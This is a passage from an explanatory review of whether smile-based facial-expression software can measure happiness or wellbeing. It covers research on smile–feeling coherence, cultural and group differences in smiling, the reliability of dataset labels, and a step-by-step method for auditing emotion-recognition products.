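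These averages cover several emotions, so they don't estimate coherence for happiness alone. Happiness fell between disgust, which had the highest coherence, and surprise, which had the lowest, and the results varied between samples. The results also depend on how much of the face has to move to count as a smile. In the joke experiment, 57% of participants raised their lip corners but only 23% also raised their cheeks, so more than twice as many count as smiling if raised lip corners are enough. Software that counts any raised lip corner should be judged by this looser rule.

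Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They calculate that the association is up to one and a half times as large as a typical finding in social psychology, and that it exceeds 76% of the results of earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded within-person designs and left studies of amusement out of their main analyses of happiness. Witkower and colleagues think the effects would be larger with these studies included.

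Both teams had prior views on the question. Fernández-Dols has long argued that smiles are social tools, and Tracy had co-written the 2019 defence of basic emotion theory. But most of the disagreement is about what to compare the numbers with. Effects in social psychology are usually small, so a correlation of .30 is respectable there, and it is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. It is still poor evidence about any one person. By the same calculation as before, it would let software guess correctly about 60% of the time whether someone's feeling was above or below the midpoint, which should not satisfy anyone deciding whether to act on an individual's score.

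The objection about within-person designs is strong because those designs remove differences between people that are unrelated to whether feelings change facial expressions. The objection about amusement supports the use of face scores less than it seems to. Including amusement would very likely raise the figure for happiness, given what Reisenzein and colleagues found, but the increase would show that smiles track amusement, and a person can have a good day without finding much of it funny.

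### Two studies from 2026

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, ran the kind of test that a developer of facial-expression scores would run. Korean adults sat alone at a laptop and watched joyful, sad, frightening and neutral clips from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube while a webcam filmed them. Commercial software scored their expressions. After each half of the session, the participants looked at screenshots of the clips and rated how they had felt.

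Among the 148 people in the analysis, those who reported more joy at the joyful clips also tended to get higher joy scores from the software, with a rank correlation of .43. The correlation was .28 for anxiety and .14 for sadness, and the sadness figure was too small to distinguish from chance. Smiling was therefore the best of the three signals, as most theorists would expect. But even with a correlation of .43, a guess based on someone's joy score about whether they enjoyed the clips more than most people would be wrong over a third of the time.

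The software's typical joy score was about 22 out of 100 during joyful clips and close to zero during neutral ones. These averages show that the software can tell a joyful clip from a neutral one, but they don't show whether it can tell which viewers enjoyed the joyful clips, which is a much harder task.

Women also smiled more than men at the joyful clips without reporting significantly more joy. An app that used smiling to measure joy would rate the women as happier.

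The study compares different people, who vary in expressiveness, and had them rate their feelings from memory, both of which probably lower the correlation. The clips from comedy shows probably raise it, because they mostly produce amusement, so the study can't show how well the software would track quieter kinds of happiness.

Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, studied those quieter kinds directly. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions and describe them to a camera while alone in a room. Participants then watched their recordings and chose the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely, which produced 3,541 clips. The researchers coded the clips with software and kept the ten facial movements on which the software agreed well enough with a trained coder.

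They then tested whether each movement was more common for one emotion than across the whole set.

- Eight emotions had more smiling than expected: amusement, elation, excitement, positive surprise, schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune), sensory pleasure, tenderness and triumph.
- Nine had some distinctive movement, but it wasn't a smile. Hope and inspiration came with raised eyebrows, and determination with a raised chin. The others were gratitude, interest, moral elevation, pride, relief and sexual desire.
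- Five had no distinctive movement: admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected and amae, a Japanese term for the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence.

This comparison is with the other positive emotions, and people smiled a lot during all of them, so it doesn't show that grateful or hopeful people don't smile. Smiles appeared in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% more often than expected, so the expected rate must have been about 74%. Gratitude would count as having no distinctive smile even if grateful people smiled about three-quarters of the time. Manokara and colleagues call the effects small.

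The study shows that smiles are of little use for telling which pleasant emotion someone feels. It can't show how well smiles separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, because nobody told an unpleasant story. The 74% figure also can't be applied to daily life, since the participants knew they were on camera and picked their own most expressive moments.

Manokara and colleagues suggest that smiling may be characteristic of energetic pleasures felt in the moment, rather than pleasures that involve looking back or ahead. Most of the eight emotions fit that description well, though tenderness fits it badly. If the suggestion is right, a smile count would favour excitement over gratitude or hope. The researchers excluded calm and peaceful feelings on the grounds that they last longer than a typical emotion, so how a smile count would treat calm is unknown. This is a serious gap because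 statistical offices measure wellbeing partly by asking people how calm they felt.

### When smiles and happiness come apart

Outside the laboratory, Kraut and Johnston found happy bowlers who weren't smiling, and Fernández-Dols and his team found the same among Olympic athletes. According to the news site Pieuvre, the team examined the faces of gold medallists as they received their medals. The winners rarely smiled except when interacting with someone. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, reports that the team also studied football fans and bullfighters, and concluded that smiles are tools for dealing with other people.

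An Olympic victory stirs much stronger feelings than a laboratory can, so it is hard to argue that the winners' emotion was too weak to show. It is less clear which emotion they felt. An athlete on the podium may be relieved, proud or moved, and in the Dutch study none of these had a distinctive smile. A basic emotion theorist could therefore say that the medallists weren't feeling the sort of happiness that produces a smile. Even if that is right, a smile score would still give a low rating to one of the best moments of an athlete's life.

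People also often smile when they are not happy. *No smile like another* reviews evidence that people smile when they are embarrassed or sad, sometimes to follow social norms or to make themselves feel better. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* cites research in which people produced even Duchenne smiles in unpleasant circumstances.

Nikolic and colleagues describe a review of 49 neuroscientific articles which concluded that emotional experience and expression are at least partly separable. Control systems in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, regulate how much of a feeling shows on the face. Ralph Adolphs, who co-wrote the 2019 review led by Barrett, goes further and proposes that expressions are largely independent of conscious experience. If he is right, a person's face could be a good guide to their emotional state but a poor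 guide to what they would say they feel. Wellbeing surveys ask people what they feel, so a face score that accurately tracked emotional states could still be a poor measure of wellbeing.

### Whether the eyes give away real enjoyment

A developer might hope to exclude polite smiles by counting only those that reach the eyes. The classic evidence for this idea comes from *The Duchenne smile* (Ekman, Davidson and Friesen, 1990), which compared people's smiles with and without activity in the muscle around the eye as they watched pleasant and unpleasant films. Unlike other smiles, those with this activity, called Duchenne smiles, were more common during the pleasant films and were associated with reports of positive emotion and with differences in activity between the two sides of the brain.

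The rival explanation is that a broad smile pushes up the cheeks whatever the person feels, so happy people show more Duchenne smiles only because they smile more broadly. Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead tested this by comparing spontaneous smiles at something amusing with smiles that people produced on request. Girard, Shandar and colleagues report in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* that Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both conditions. They were stronger than other smiles, with an average lip movement intensity of 3.11 compared with 0.97, according to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*. Duchenne smiles on request were the most intense, at 3.37, compared with 2.85 for spontaneous ones.

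Role-playing gives a similar result. The Psychologist describes a study in which 96 students acted out scenes of real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, and of faked pleasure, such as receiving an unwanted gift. Coders saw Duchenne smiles in 31% of the real-pleasure scenes and 24% of the faked-pleasure scenes. Because the students were acting in both, the study shows that people can produce a Duchenne smile at will but provides little evidence of how often they do.

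Girard and colleagues ran the most thorough test, on 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, sang an improvised song, had darts thrown at a board near their head, and held a hand in ice water for as long as they could. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they felt. Expert coders scored the cheeks and lip corners in every frame of the most intense 15 seconds or so of each recording.

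Taken alone, cheek raising predicted amusement. When cheek raising was one standard deviation stronger, amusement was 0.22 standard deviations higher. This effect fell to 0.08 when the researchers accounted for how strongly the lip corners rose, while lip corner raising still had an effect of 0.25. Amusement barely helped predict how far the cheeks rose once the strength of the smile was known.

This is strong evidence for the rival explanation, but there is still a little support for the old idea. Among intense smiles, those with stronger cheek raising went with somewhat more amusement. Participants also gave only one amusement rating per task, so all of a person's smiles during the song, for example, got the same score. That would hide any difference between a real laugh and an awkward grin a few seconds apart.

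In the team's later report, 90% of the smiles that came with positive emotion were Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks, but so were 80% of the smiles that came without it (Spice, 2021, *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*, Carnegie Mellon University). If half of all smiles are happy, seeing raised cheeks increases the chance that a given smile is happy from 50% to only 53%. Their absence is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 33%, but few smiles lacked them. People who watched the videos still tended to take raised cheeks as a sign of more positive emotion, and software trained on labels from such viewers would learn the same mistake.

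A developer would therefore do better to measure how strongly the lip corners rise than to add a detector for the eyes. But the lip corners, the cheeks and the participant's sex together explained only about 30% of the variation in amusement.

### What a single smile implies

In a hypothetical example, a person is happy in 400 of 1,000 moments. They smile in 30% of the happy moments (120) and 10% of the other 600 (60). They are therefore happy in 120 of the 180 moments when they smile, or 67%, and in 280 of the 820 moments when they don't, or 34%. The correlation between smiling and happiness in this example is .26, which is within the range the studies report.

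The table keeps the 400 happy moments and changes how often the person smiles.

| Smiles in happy moments | Smiles in other moments | Chance that a smile is happy | Chance that an unsmiling moment is happy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% | .53 |
| 30% | 1% | 95% | 32% | .43 |
| 30% | 10% | 67% | 34% | .26 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 37% | .11 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
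| 30% | 40% | 33% | 44% | −.10 |

The score is useless if a person smiles equally often whether happy or unhappy, because a smile then leaves the chance of happiness at 40%. It is misleading if the person smiles more often when unhappy, as a waiter might if he smiles at customers through a miserable shift and then relaxes at home with a blank face.

The second row describes someone who almost never smiles without being happy, but who is also happy in nearly a third of the moments when they aren't smiling. An app could reasonably take this person's smile as strong evidence that they are happy, but it would have no grounds for concluding from a straight face that they are not.

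Counting smiles over a month doesn't solve the problem. With the original rates, each extra happy moment adds only 0.2 smiles on average, because the person would have smiled in 10% of those moments anyway. Suppose the count rises from 180 to 216. Happy moments might have risen from 400 to 580, which would be a large improvement in the person's life. Or they might have stayed at 400 while the person began smiling in 16% of the other moments instead of 10%, perhaps because of a new job with more meetings. The developer would have to ask the person how they felt to find out which had happened.

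## Checking whether the link holds across cultures and groups

A company that sells one smile score in sixty countries assumes that happy people smile about equally readily in all of them. Few researchers have tested this. Most cross-cultural studies test whether people in different places recognize a smile as a sign of happiness, but a smile score depends on production, meaning what people's faces do when they are happy. People everywhere could recognize a smile as a sign of happiness even if happy people smiled more readily in some places than in others, just as they might all agree that a shaken fist means anger even if angry people rarely shake their fists.

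The recognition studies are still worth examining because they provide much of the evidence for universal expressions and because software often learns from viewers' labels.

### Matching faces to words and stories

*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) traces the two main methods to Charles Darwin. Darwin showed people photographs of faces and let them name the emotions in their own words, and their answers varied a lot. He also surveyed missionaries and well-travelled colleagues about people in remote places, but those questions named the emotion, for instance by asking whether shame made people blush.

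Ekman's fieldwork was closer to Darwin's survey. Besides asking the Fore of Papua New Guinea to pose, his team told them short stories, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and asked them to pick the matching photograph from two or three. In related studies, people matched photographs to emotion words. *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016) cites a median of 88% for matching smiles to happiness in earlier studies of this kind. No other face consistently did as well.

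These tasks make agreement easy. With two or three options, people can often find the expected answer by elimination. The smile was also usually the only pleasant face, so anyone who could tell pleasant from unpleasant would get it right. Stories add another clue. Someone who hears about a bad smell may pick the wrinkled nose because people wrinkle their noses at bad smells, without thinking about disgust. Gendron and colleagues cite an experiment in which this type of task made even invented emotion categories look universal.

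The early records also have problems. Sorenson, a member of Ekman's expedition, later described the difficulty of working through translators, who may have steered people towards the answers they thought the visitors wanted. Sorenson and Ekman each published results for the Sadong of Borneo with the same sample size and pattern of errors, but Sorenson wrote that the participants had named the emotions freely, and Ekman that they had chosen from a list. Ekman later indicated that he hadn't used free naming. Agreement among the participants would be much stronger evidence if they had chosen their own words.

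Crivelli and Jarillo tried to avoid the translation problem by learning the local languages and spending months in the communities they studied. Their co-authors, Russell and Fernández-Dols, were established critics of Ekman's theory. The team tested 68 children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and 113 children in Madrid. Each participant heard one emotion word and pointed to the person who felt that way in a set of six photographs, one of them neutral. The Spanish children always chose the smile for happiness, while the young Trobrianders chose it 58% of the time. In a similar study on an island off Mozambique, 36 young Mwani people chose it 56% of the time.

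Only 13 of the Trobrianders heard the word for happiness, and each answered twice. Even if those 26 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 74%. In another 23% of the happiness trials, they chose the neutral face, and Crivelli and colleagues suggest that offering this option might explain why their figure is 30 points below the earlier median. Some of these children apparently thought a happy person could look calm. When asked who was angry, the Trobrianders pointed to the smile in 20% of trials and to the scowl in only 7%.

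### Sorting and naming faces

A researcher can avoid supplying emotion words by asking people to sort photographs. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) gave 36 photographs to people from the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in Namibia, and to visitors at a science museum in Boston. The photographs showed six people each posing six expressions. Participants sorted them into piles of people who felt the same. Half did this without being given emotion words, and the other half heard a list of six emotion words before and during the task.

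In the free version, the Himba put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, and made one group of mostly neutral photographs. They didn't separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses the way Ekman's theory predicts. The emotion words helped the Americans form all six expected groups but helped the Himba much less. Free sorting is a harder test than matching, and the Himba still grouped the smiles together. But the smile was again the only pleasant expression in the set, so they could have been grouping the photographs by pleasantness.

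The two groups also described their piles differently. The Himba used an average of 2.4 action descriptions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something", and 0.8 emotion words, while the Americans used an average of 0.8 action descriptions and 4.5 emotion words. Someone who calls a face "laughing" has described what it is doing, and may or may not think the person is happy.

Free naming gives participants the fewest hints. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues used it with 43 adults from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and 45 Americans. For the smile, 44% of the Hadza gave a word for happiness, compared with 78% of the Americans. Many of the Hadza (58%) said the person was laughing or smiling, and some of them also gave an emotion word. About a fifth said "good", which also describes a pleasant state, but a researcher who counted only "happy" would miss it.

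The table lists these results and those from a 2008 study by Tracy and Robins in Burkina Faso, as described by Crivelli and colleagues. The participants' ages and the photographs varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Participants | Task | Smile matched to happiness | Lowest rate for another face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in Burkina Faso | Matching faces and words from a set | 84% | 30% |
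| Young Trobrianders | Pointing to one of six faces | 58% | 7% |
| Young Mwani | Pointing to one of six faces | 56% | 22% |
| Spanish children | Pointing to one of six faces | 100% | 83% |
| Hadza adults | Naming freely | 44% | 0% |
| American adults | Naming freely | 78% | 67% |

People match the smile to its expected emotion more often than they do most other faces, whichever method researchers use. The Hadza sometimes did better with a scowl. About two-thirds of them called it angry, but they often called pouts and gasps angry too. In a second Hadza study, participants chose which of two faces matched a story, and they did better when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant than when the two had the same level of pleasantness and activation.

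A developer who wants to measure only how pleasant someone feels doesn't need viewers to tell joy from pride or relief. The fairly strong evidence that people widely read smiles as pleasant gives this narrower measure some support, but it covers only how viewers judge posed faces.

### Six million videos from 144 countries

Researchers get closer to measuring how people produce expressions when they record what people do in a given situation. The easiest way is to ask people to imagine the situation. *The expression of awe* describes a study in which students in China, India, South Korea, Japan and the United States imagined 22 situations and expressed themselves freely. When they imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall, the movements common to all five countries included raised eyebrows, an open mouth and a smile. A movement counted as common if at least half the participants made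 it, so up to half may not have made it. The students were also posing, a weakness the study shares with Ekman's work with the Fore.

Alan Cowen and others tried to study behaviour outside the laboratory, on a far larger scale. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) and *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* (Scientific American) explain how.

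1. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and chose emotion labels for the face in each. They gave 273,599 ratings, or about 1.5 per clip. Nobody trained them or defined the labels, because the researchers wanted to know how an ordinary person would see the faces.
2. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these labels from the moving face. They used the 16 labels on which it performed best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.
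3. Another network looked at three million videos filmed on phones and assigned them to 653 contexts, such as weddings, weight lifting and fireworks.
4. Within each of 12 world regions, the researchers correlated each expression with each context. They then compared the resulting patterns between regions.

Faces that the network labelled as amused were more common in videos of practical jokes, awed faces in videos of fireworks, and triumphant faces in videos of sport. Cowen and Prasad report that the regions shared 70% of the pattern and up to 30% varied. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones.

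The network that identified contexts had access to people's faces, so it might have classified a video as a wedding partly because people were smiling. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, identifying contexts only from text such as titles and descriptions. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

Barrett objected in a commentary on the study that the emotion labels were the raters' interpretations of the faces. The raters, all English speakers from India, had to choose words such as "anger" rather than describe movements such as a scowl, and the network learned to reproduce their interpretations. Strictly, "amusement" in the results therefore means a face that such raters would tend to call amused.

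This objection casts more doubt on the names given to the expressions than on the finding that similar-looking faces appear in similar situations around the world, since the same network judged every region. However, the raters saw whole clips with one face highlighted. If they called a face triumphant partly because the person was in a stadium, the network could have learned to associate triumph with the sort of face that appears in stadiums. The text-only analysis doesn't address this, because it only stops faces from influencing the context labels, not context from influencing the face labels.

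Even without these problems, a link between situations and faces would be little evidence of what people feel. Guests may smile at a wedding because they are happy, because they are greeting people, or because someone is filming them. Ekman and Fridlund would both have predicted such a link. Cowen agrees that the study doesn't measure feelings, and told Scientific American that the same expression at a sports event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

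The 70% figure also can't show whether people in different regions smile equally often or equally broadly. Suppose that in every context, people in one region smiled half as intensely as people elsewhere. The correlations between smiling and each context would stay the same, because a correlation ignores the scale of the measurements, but people in that region would get far lower smile scores.

### Comparing faces with reported feelings

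Cowen's group later collected the missing self-reports. Their study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), included 1,332 people, mostly from North America and Europe, who took the survey in English, and 61 who took it in Japanese. Participants watched short videos of events such as births and accidents while a webcam recorded them, then reported what they had felt. People and neural networks labelled the recorded faces, and the researchers used the labels to predict the reports.

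A recording of one American's face predicted the average feelings that a video produced among Americans with a correlation of .26. For one Japanese participant and the Japanese average, the correlation was .14. The researchers estimate that averaging reactions over enough people would raise these correlations to .70 and .80. Many viewers' faces together can therefore show fairly well which videos an audience finds amusing or disgusting, even though any one viewer's face is a poor guide to how the audience felt.

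The researchers then tested whether a model trained in one country worked in the other. This experiment matters most to a company that wants to use its face score in other countries.

| Model trained in | Tested in | Correlation with raw expressions | Correlation after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | United States | .54 | .61 |
| United States | Japan | .01 | .67 |

The researchers adjusted the scores for each type of expression by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a face counted as intense only by local standards. This made little difference between countries in North America and Europe, but it turned the American model from useless to fairly accurate in Japan. The researchers conclude that expressions mean much the same in the United States and Japan but differ in intensity. Expressions of joy and amusement were over 60% more pronounced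 in the United States, Canada and Europe than in Japan.

These correlations combine 21 kinds of feeling, so they don't show how well a smile score alone would work across cultures. The Japanese group was also small. The researchers told everyone to use their faces expressively, because some people in pilot versions said they had suppressed their reactions, and people in the two countries may have followed this instruction to different degrees. An app's users might also suppress their reactions if they know they are on camera.

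Subtracting each country's average removes differences in expressive style, but it also removes any real difference in average happiness. A company can use the adjusted scores to find out which videos Japanese viewers enjoy most, but not whether Japanese viewers are happier than American ones.

Cowen was by then at Hume AI, a company that makes software for analysing expressions, and his colleagues there have continued the work. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries mimic faces from photographs and rate, in their own languages, what each expression meant. They found 28 distinct dimensions of expression. Having people in several countries rate faces in their own languages partly answers the complaint about relying on raters from one country. But the study again measured what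 faces mean to people, and gave no evidence of what the people in the photographs felt.

### How much people smile, and what for

In February 2026, Gallant, Mazerolle and others published a review of 21 studies, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. They conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely similar across cultures but vary in intensity and frequency, while posed expressions differ more. A smile score measures intensity and frequency, so it could seriously misjudge wellbeing across cultures even if smiles are universal.

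Several of the reviewed studies show that cultural differences in smiling appear early in life. In one, three-year-old European American girls smiled more than Chinese girls of the same age, whether the Chinese girls lived in China or the United States. Eight-year-old Chinese boys smiled more intensely at a computer game when they played in a team than when they played alone, but Dutch boys didn't. If a wellbeing score based on smiling rose just because a child had company, it would mislead a developer more about the Chinese boys.

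The cultural differences a system records can also depend on when it records the face. At the 2004 Olympics, athletes from many countries made similar faces just after winning or losing. Within a few seconds, those from more collectivist countries, where people tend to put the group's harmony first, were more likely to mask their feelings. Recording only those later seconds would show a cultural difference that was hardly there at the start.

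Gallant and colleagues take the evidence on spontaneous expressions as support for universality, which is reasonable if the claim is about which movements people make. But the same event can produce different feelings in different people, so comparing their faces afterward cannot show whether equally happy people smile equally. The Chinese girls may have smiled less because they were less amused, or because they were equally amused but showed it less.

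Psychologists have proposed several reasons why smiling norms differ. In 2015, Magdalena Rychlowska and colleagues argued that one is the history of migration. They reasoned that people whose ancestors came from many countries couldn't rely on shared customs or language, so they had more need to make their feelings and intentions obvious. Across 32 countries, people were more likely to believe in showing emotions openly if their country's population had more varied ancestry. In a survey of nine countries, ancestry also helped to explain what people thought smiles were for, such as showing pleasure, making friends or asserting superiority.

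Jeanne Tsai studies ideal affect, the feelings that people would like to have. European Americans tend to value excitement more, and calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese do. Tsai's team also found that leaders of countries whose people value excitement show more excited, open smiles in official photographs. A smile score could therefore be lower for someone who wants a calm life and has one than for someone who wants an exciting life and has only partly achieved it.

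Smiling can damage a person's reputation. In a 2016 study, Kuba Krys and colleagues asked people in 44 cultures to judge photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. In some cultures, people rated the smiling faces as less intelligent. People in societies with more corruption also trusted those who smiled less. Someone who has learned to keep a straight face among strangers might do the same in front of a phone on a crowded train.

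### People whose faces show less, or show it differently

Differences between groups within a country can be just as large a problem. The evidence on older people is mixed. Sato and Saito (2024), in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, list nine studies that found no age difference in how strongly people express emotions, seven that found weaker expressions in older people and four stronger ones.

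Sato and Saito found only three studies that compared how closely older and younger people's faces follow their feelings. One, which used sad films, found no difference. In another, participants rated how pleasant they felt throughout five films, and frowning tracked unpleasant feelings less closely in older people. In the third, participants ate flavoured gels, and the link between pleasantness and activity in a chewing muscle was weaker in older people. Sato and Saito don't report a weaker link for the smiling muscle, although both of the later studies measured it. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about scores that count frowns, but are much weaker evidence about scores that count only smiles.

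Sato and Saito also cite research showing that people whose bodily responses match their feelings more closely tend to have higher psychological wellbeing. If the same is true of faces, a face score would be least accurate for the people with the lowest wellbeing. Older people seem to be an exception, since they tend to report high wellbeing.

Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, a symptom called hypomimia or masked face. Because the cause is a movement disorder, a person can enjoy a joke as much as before but barely smile. Comparing their scores with their own past scores would help only while the disease was stable. If it progressed, an app would record the gradual loss of facial movement as declining happiness.

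People with depression may also smile less, but for them a lower score can be partly correct, because depression often reduces pleasure. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed Cowen's 2021 paper before publication, thinks software could measure the severity of depression from faces in a setting such as a clinical interview, but not from people on the street. In an interview, everyone answers similar questions and the clinician knows why they are there. A phone camera records people without these controls, so someone with a flat expression could be depressed, have Parkinson's disease or just be reading.

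A 2018 meta-analysis led by Dominic Trevisan found that autistic people, on average, make facial expressions less often and for less time than other people, but not less intensely. Observers also judged their expressions to be of lower quality. Software trained on observer labels could therefore count too few expressions from an autistic user and misread those it counts. Autistic people vary widely, so a single correction for everyone with the diagnosis would create new errors.

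### Two groups with equal wellbeing

A smiling norm can distort a ranking. In a hypothetical example, people in two groups, A and B, are equally satisfied with their lives and happy 40% of the time, but only Group A has a norm of smiling readily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moments that are happy | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of smiling in a happy moment | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of smiling in another moment | 20% | 5% |
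| Smile score (smiles per 100 moments) | 36 | 15 |
| Chance that a smile comes from a happy moment | 67% | 80% |

Group A scores more than twice as high as Group B, although the groups are equally happy. Even if Group B's members were happy all the time, they would score 30, still below Group A's 36. Yet a smile from someone in Group B is better evidence of happiness, because people there seldom smile for other reasons.

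Averaging more recordings wouldn't remove this bias. Subtracting each group's average would set both groups' averages to zero, which is correct in this case, but it would do the same if Group B were much happier.

A better correction uses the smiling rates themselves. If s is the share of moments with a smile, p the chance of smiling in a happy moment and q the chance of smiling in any other, then

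share of happy moments = (s − q) / (p − q)

This gives (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.40 for Group A and (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.25 for Group B. Both equal 40%, the correct value. A company that worked out p and q in Group A and applied them to Group B would get (0.15 − 0.20) / 0.40, or −12.5%, which is impossible. With less extreme numbers, the answer could be just as wrong but look plausible.

To find p and q, the company has to ask people in each group how they feel and compare their answers with their facial expressions. It would have to repeat this when norms change or when people start using the product in new situations. The answers may not be perfectly comparable across groups. In Cowen's 2024 study, English and Japanese ratings of how pleasant the videos felt had a correlation of .74, after a correction for differences between individuals. The two groups largely agreed about which videos were more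 pleasant, but a correlation can't show whether a 7 out of 9 meant the same amount of pleasure in both languages.

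## Auditing the software that labels faces

The correction for Groups A and B assumes that software counts everyone's smiles correctly. Buyers usually judge this from an accuracy figure, which often shows only how well the software agrees with people who looked at the same faces. Researchers have often found much weaker agreement between the software's output and what the people on camera said they felt.

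### From a video frame to an emotion word

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps in classifying an expression. The software first finds a face in the video and tracks it. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and measures how they move. Finally, it assigns the pattern an emotion word or a position on a scale.

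Many newer systems replace the intermediate measurements with a neural network that works directly on the image. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit of this kind. The toolkit finds 68 points on the face and uses them to rotate and scale every face to the same position. Separate networks then estimate which of 18 action units are present, how intense 14 action units are, which of eight expressions the face shows, and how pleasant and how activated the person's state is, the last two on scales from −1 to 1.

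A network that chooses between emotion words usually gives each word a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(happy) = e^z(happy) / Σ e^z

If the raw scores are 2 for happy, 1 for neutral and 0 for angry, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, as the Mona Lisa's scores do, so a face that fits none of the labels still gets one. FaceReader, a commercial program, instead scores each emotion separately from 0 to 1.

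The network learns these scores from labelled pictures, with developers repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce the difference between its output and the labels. The meaning of the output therefore depends on where the labels came from. For personality, Wu and colleagues use one function to predict what observers see in a face and another to predict the person's actual personality. They consider only the second unready for real-world use. The distinction is less clear for pleasantness. They class it as an internal state, but one of their datasets for it is AffectNet, a collection of faces from the internet, and nobody asked the people in those photographs how they felt.

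### Whose judgement the labels record

Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces the classifier's task to Ekman's experiments, in which people had to match each photograph to a word from a short list. Computer scientists and psychologists discussed automating this task at a meeting in 1992. Automation was attractive because a trained coder, by Ekman's estimate at the time, needed an hour to measure one minute of facial movement.

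Labelling a whole face with one word is much quicker than coding its muscles, but people often disagree about the word. Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022), in *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, reviewed the datasets that developers commonly use. In AffectNet, 92% of the images were each labelled by only one person. The rest were each labelled by two people, who agreed on 61% of them. Only six of the datasets included any measure of agreement between raters.

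Cabitza and colleagues then ran their own test. They took 30 frames from a video of an online class and asked 198 students to rate how intensely each face showed seven emotions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures agreement between ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A common recommendation is to discard data with an alpha below 0.67 and to rely fully only on data above 0.8. For enjoyment, alpha was 0.44. In a second experiment, 51 other students unknowingly rated some of the frames twice, and their agreement with their own earlier enjoyment ratings was only 0.62.

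Cabitza and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it makes no sense to speak of the actual accuracy of such systems for any practical purpose. The frames showed five people in one mild, slightly comic scene, and it is harder to agree about small differences in expression than about a laugh and a sob. Averaging several people's ratings also makes labels more reliable. If 0.44 is the reliability of one rater, the standard formula gives the average of ten raters a reliability of (10 × 0.44) / (1 + 9 × 0.44), or 0.89. Forty people labelled the images in RAF-DB, another popular dataset, so its labels may be a fairly stable record of how the faces look, though most of AffectNet's labels are not.

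Software can label facial expressions consistently and still be a poor measure of how people feel. Suppose observers' labels match what people report feeling in 60% of clips, and the software matches those labels in 90%. Because the software differs from the observers on only 10% of clips, it must match the self-reports in between 50% and 70%. A better model that matched the labels perfectly would match the self-reports in exactly 60%. The developer could truthfully advertise that agreement with the labels had risen from 90% to 100%, though users might notice no difference.

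### How to run an audit

A buyer or regulator can test a product as follows.

1. Choose a criterion that fits the claim. If the product claims to detect raised lip corners, compare it with a trained coder. If it claims to detect faces that look happy, compare it with a group of observers. If it claims to detect happiness, ask the people on camera how they feel, as close to the moment as possible.
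2. Use spontaneous faces. Dupré and colleagues cite a test in which an early program recognized 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People went from 88% to 79%.
3. Count the faces that the software can't read. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* quotes researchers who found higher errors for older people, people with darker skin and photographs taken in dim light. If the auditor drops unreadable faces, the product will look better than it is, especially for these groups.
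4. Report the errors for each emotion, and compare the total with a trivial rule. In one set of 470 videos that Dupré and colleagues used, 196 carried the label "happiness", so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42%.
5. Report the errors for each group of users, with enough people in each group to detect a difference.
6. Test in the lighting, at the camera angle and during the activity for which people will use the product.
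7. Check that the scores are calibrated. Of all the moments that get a happiness score of 0.8, people should report being happy in about 80%.

The sixth step can expose complete failures. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator study in which the researchers tried a model whose developers had reported leading results on several datasets. The model labelled every face neutral, including the very exaggerated ones the researchers later made at a webcam.

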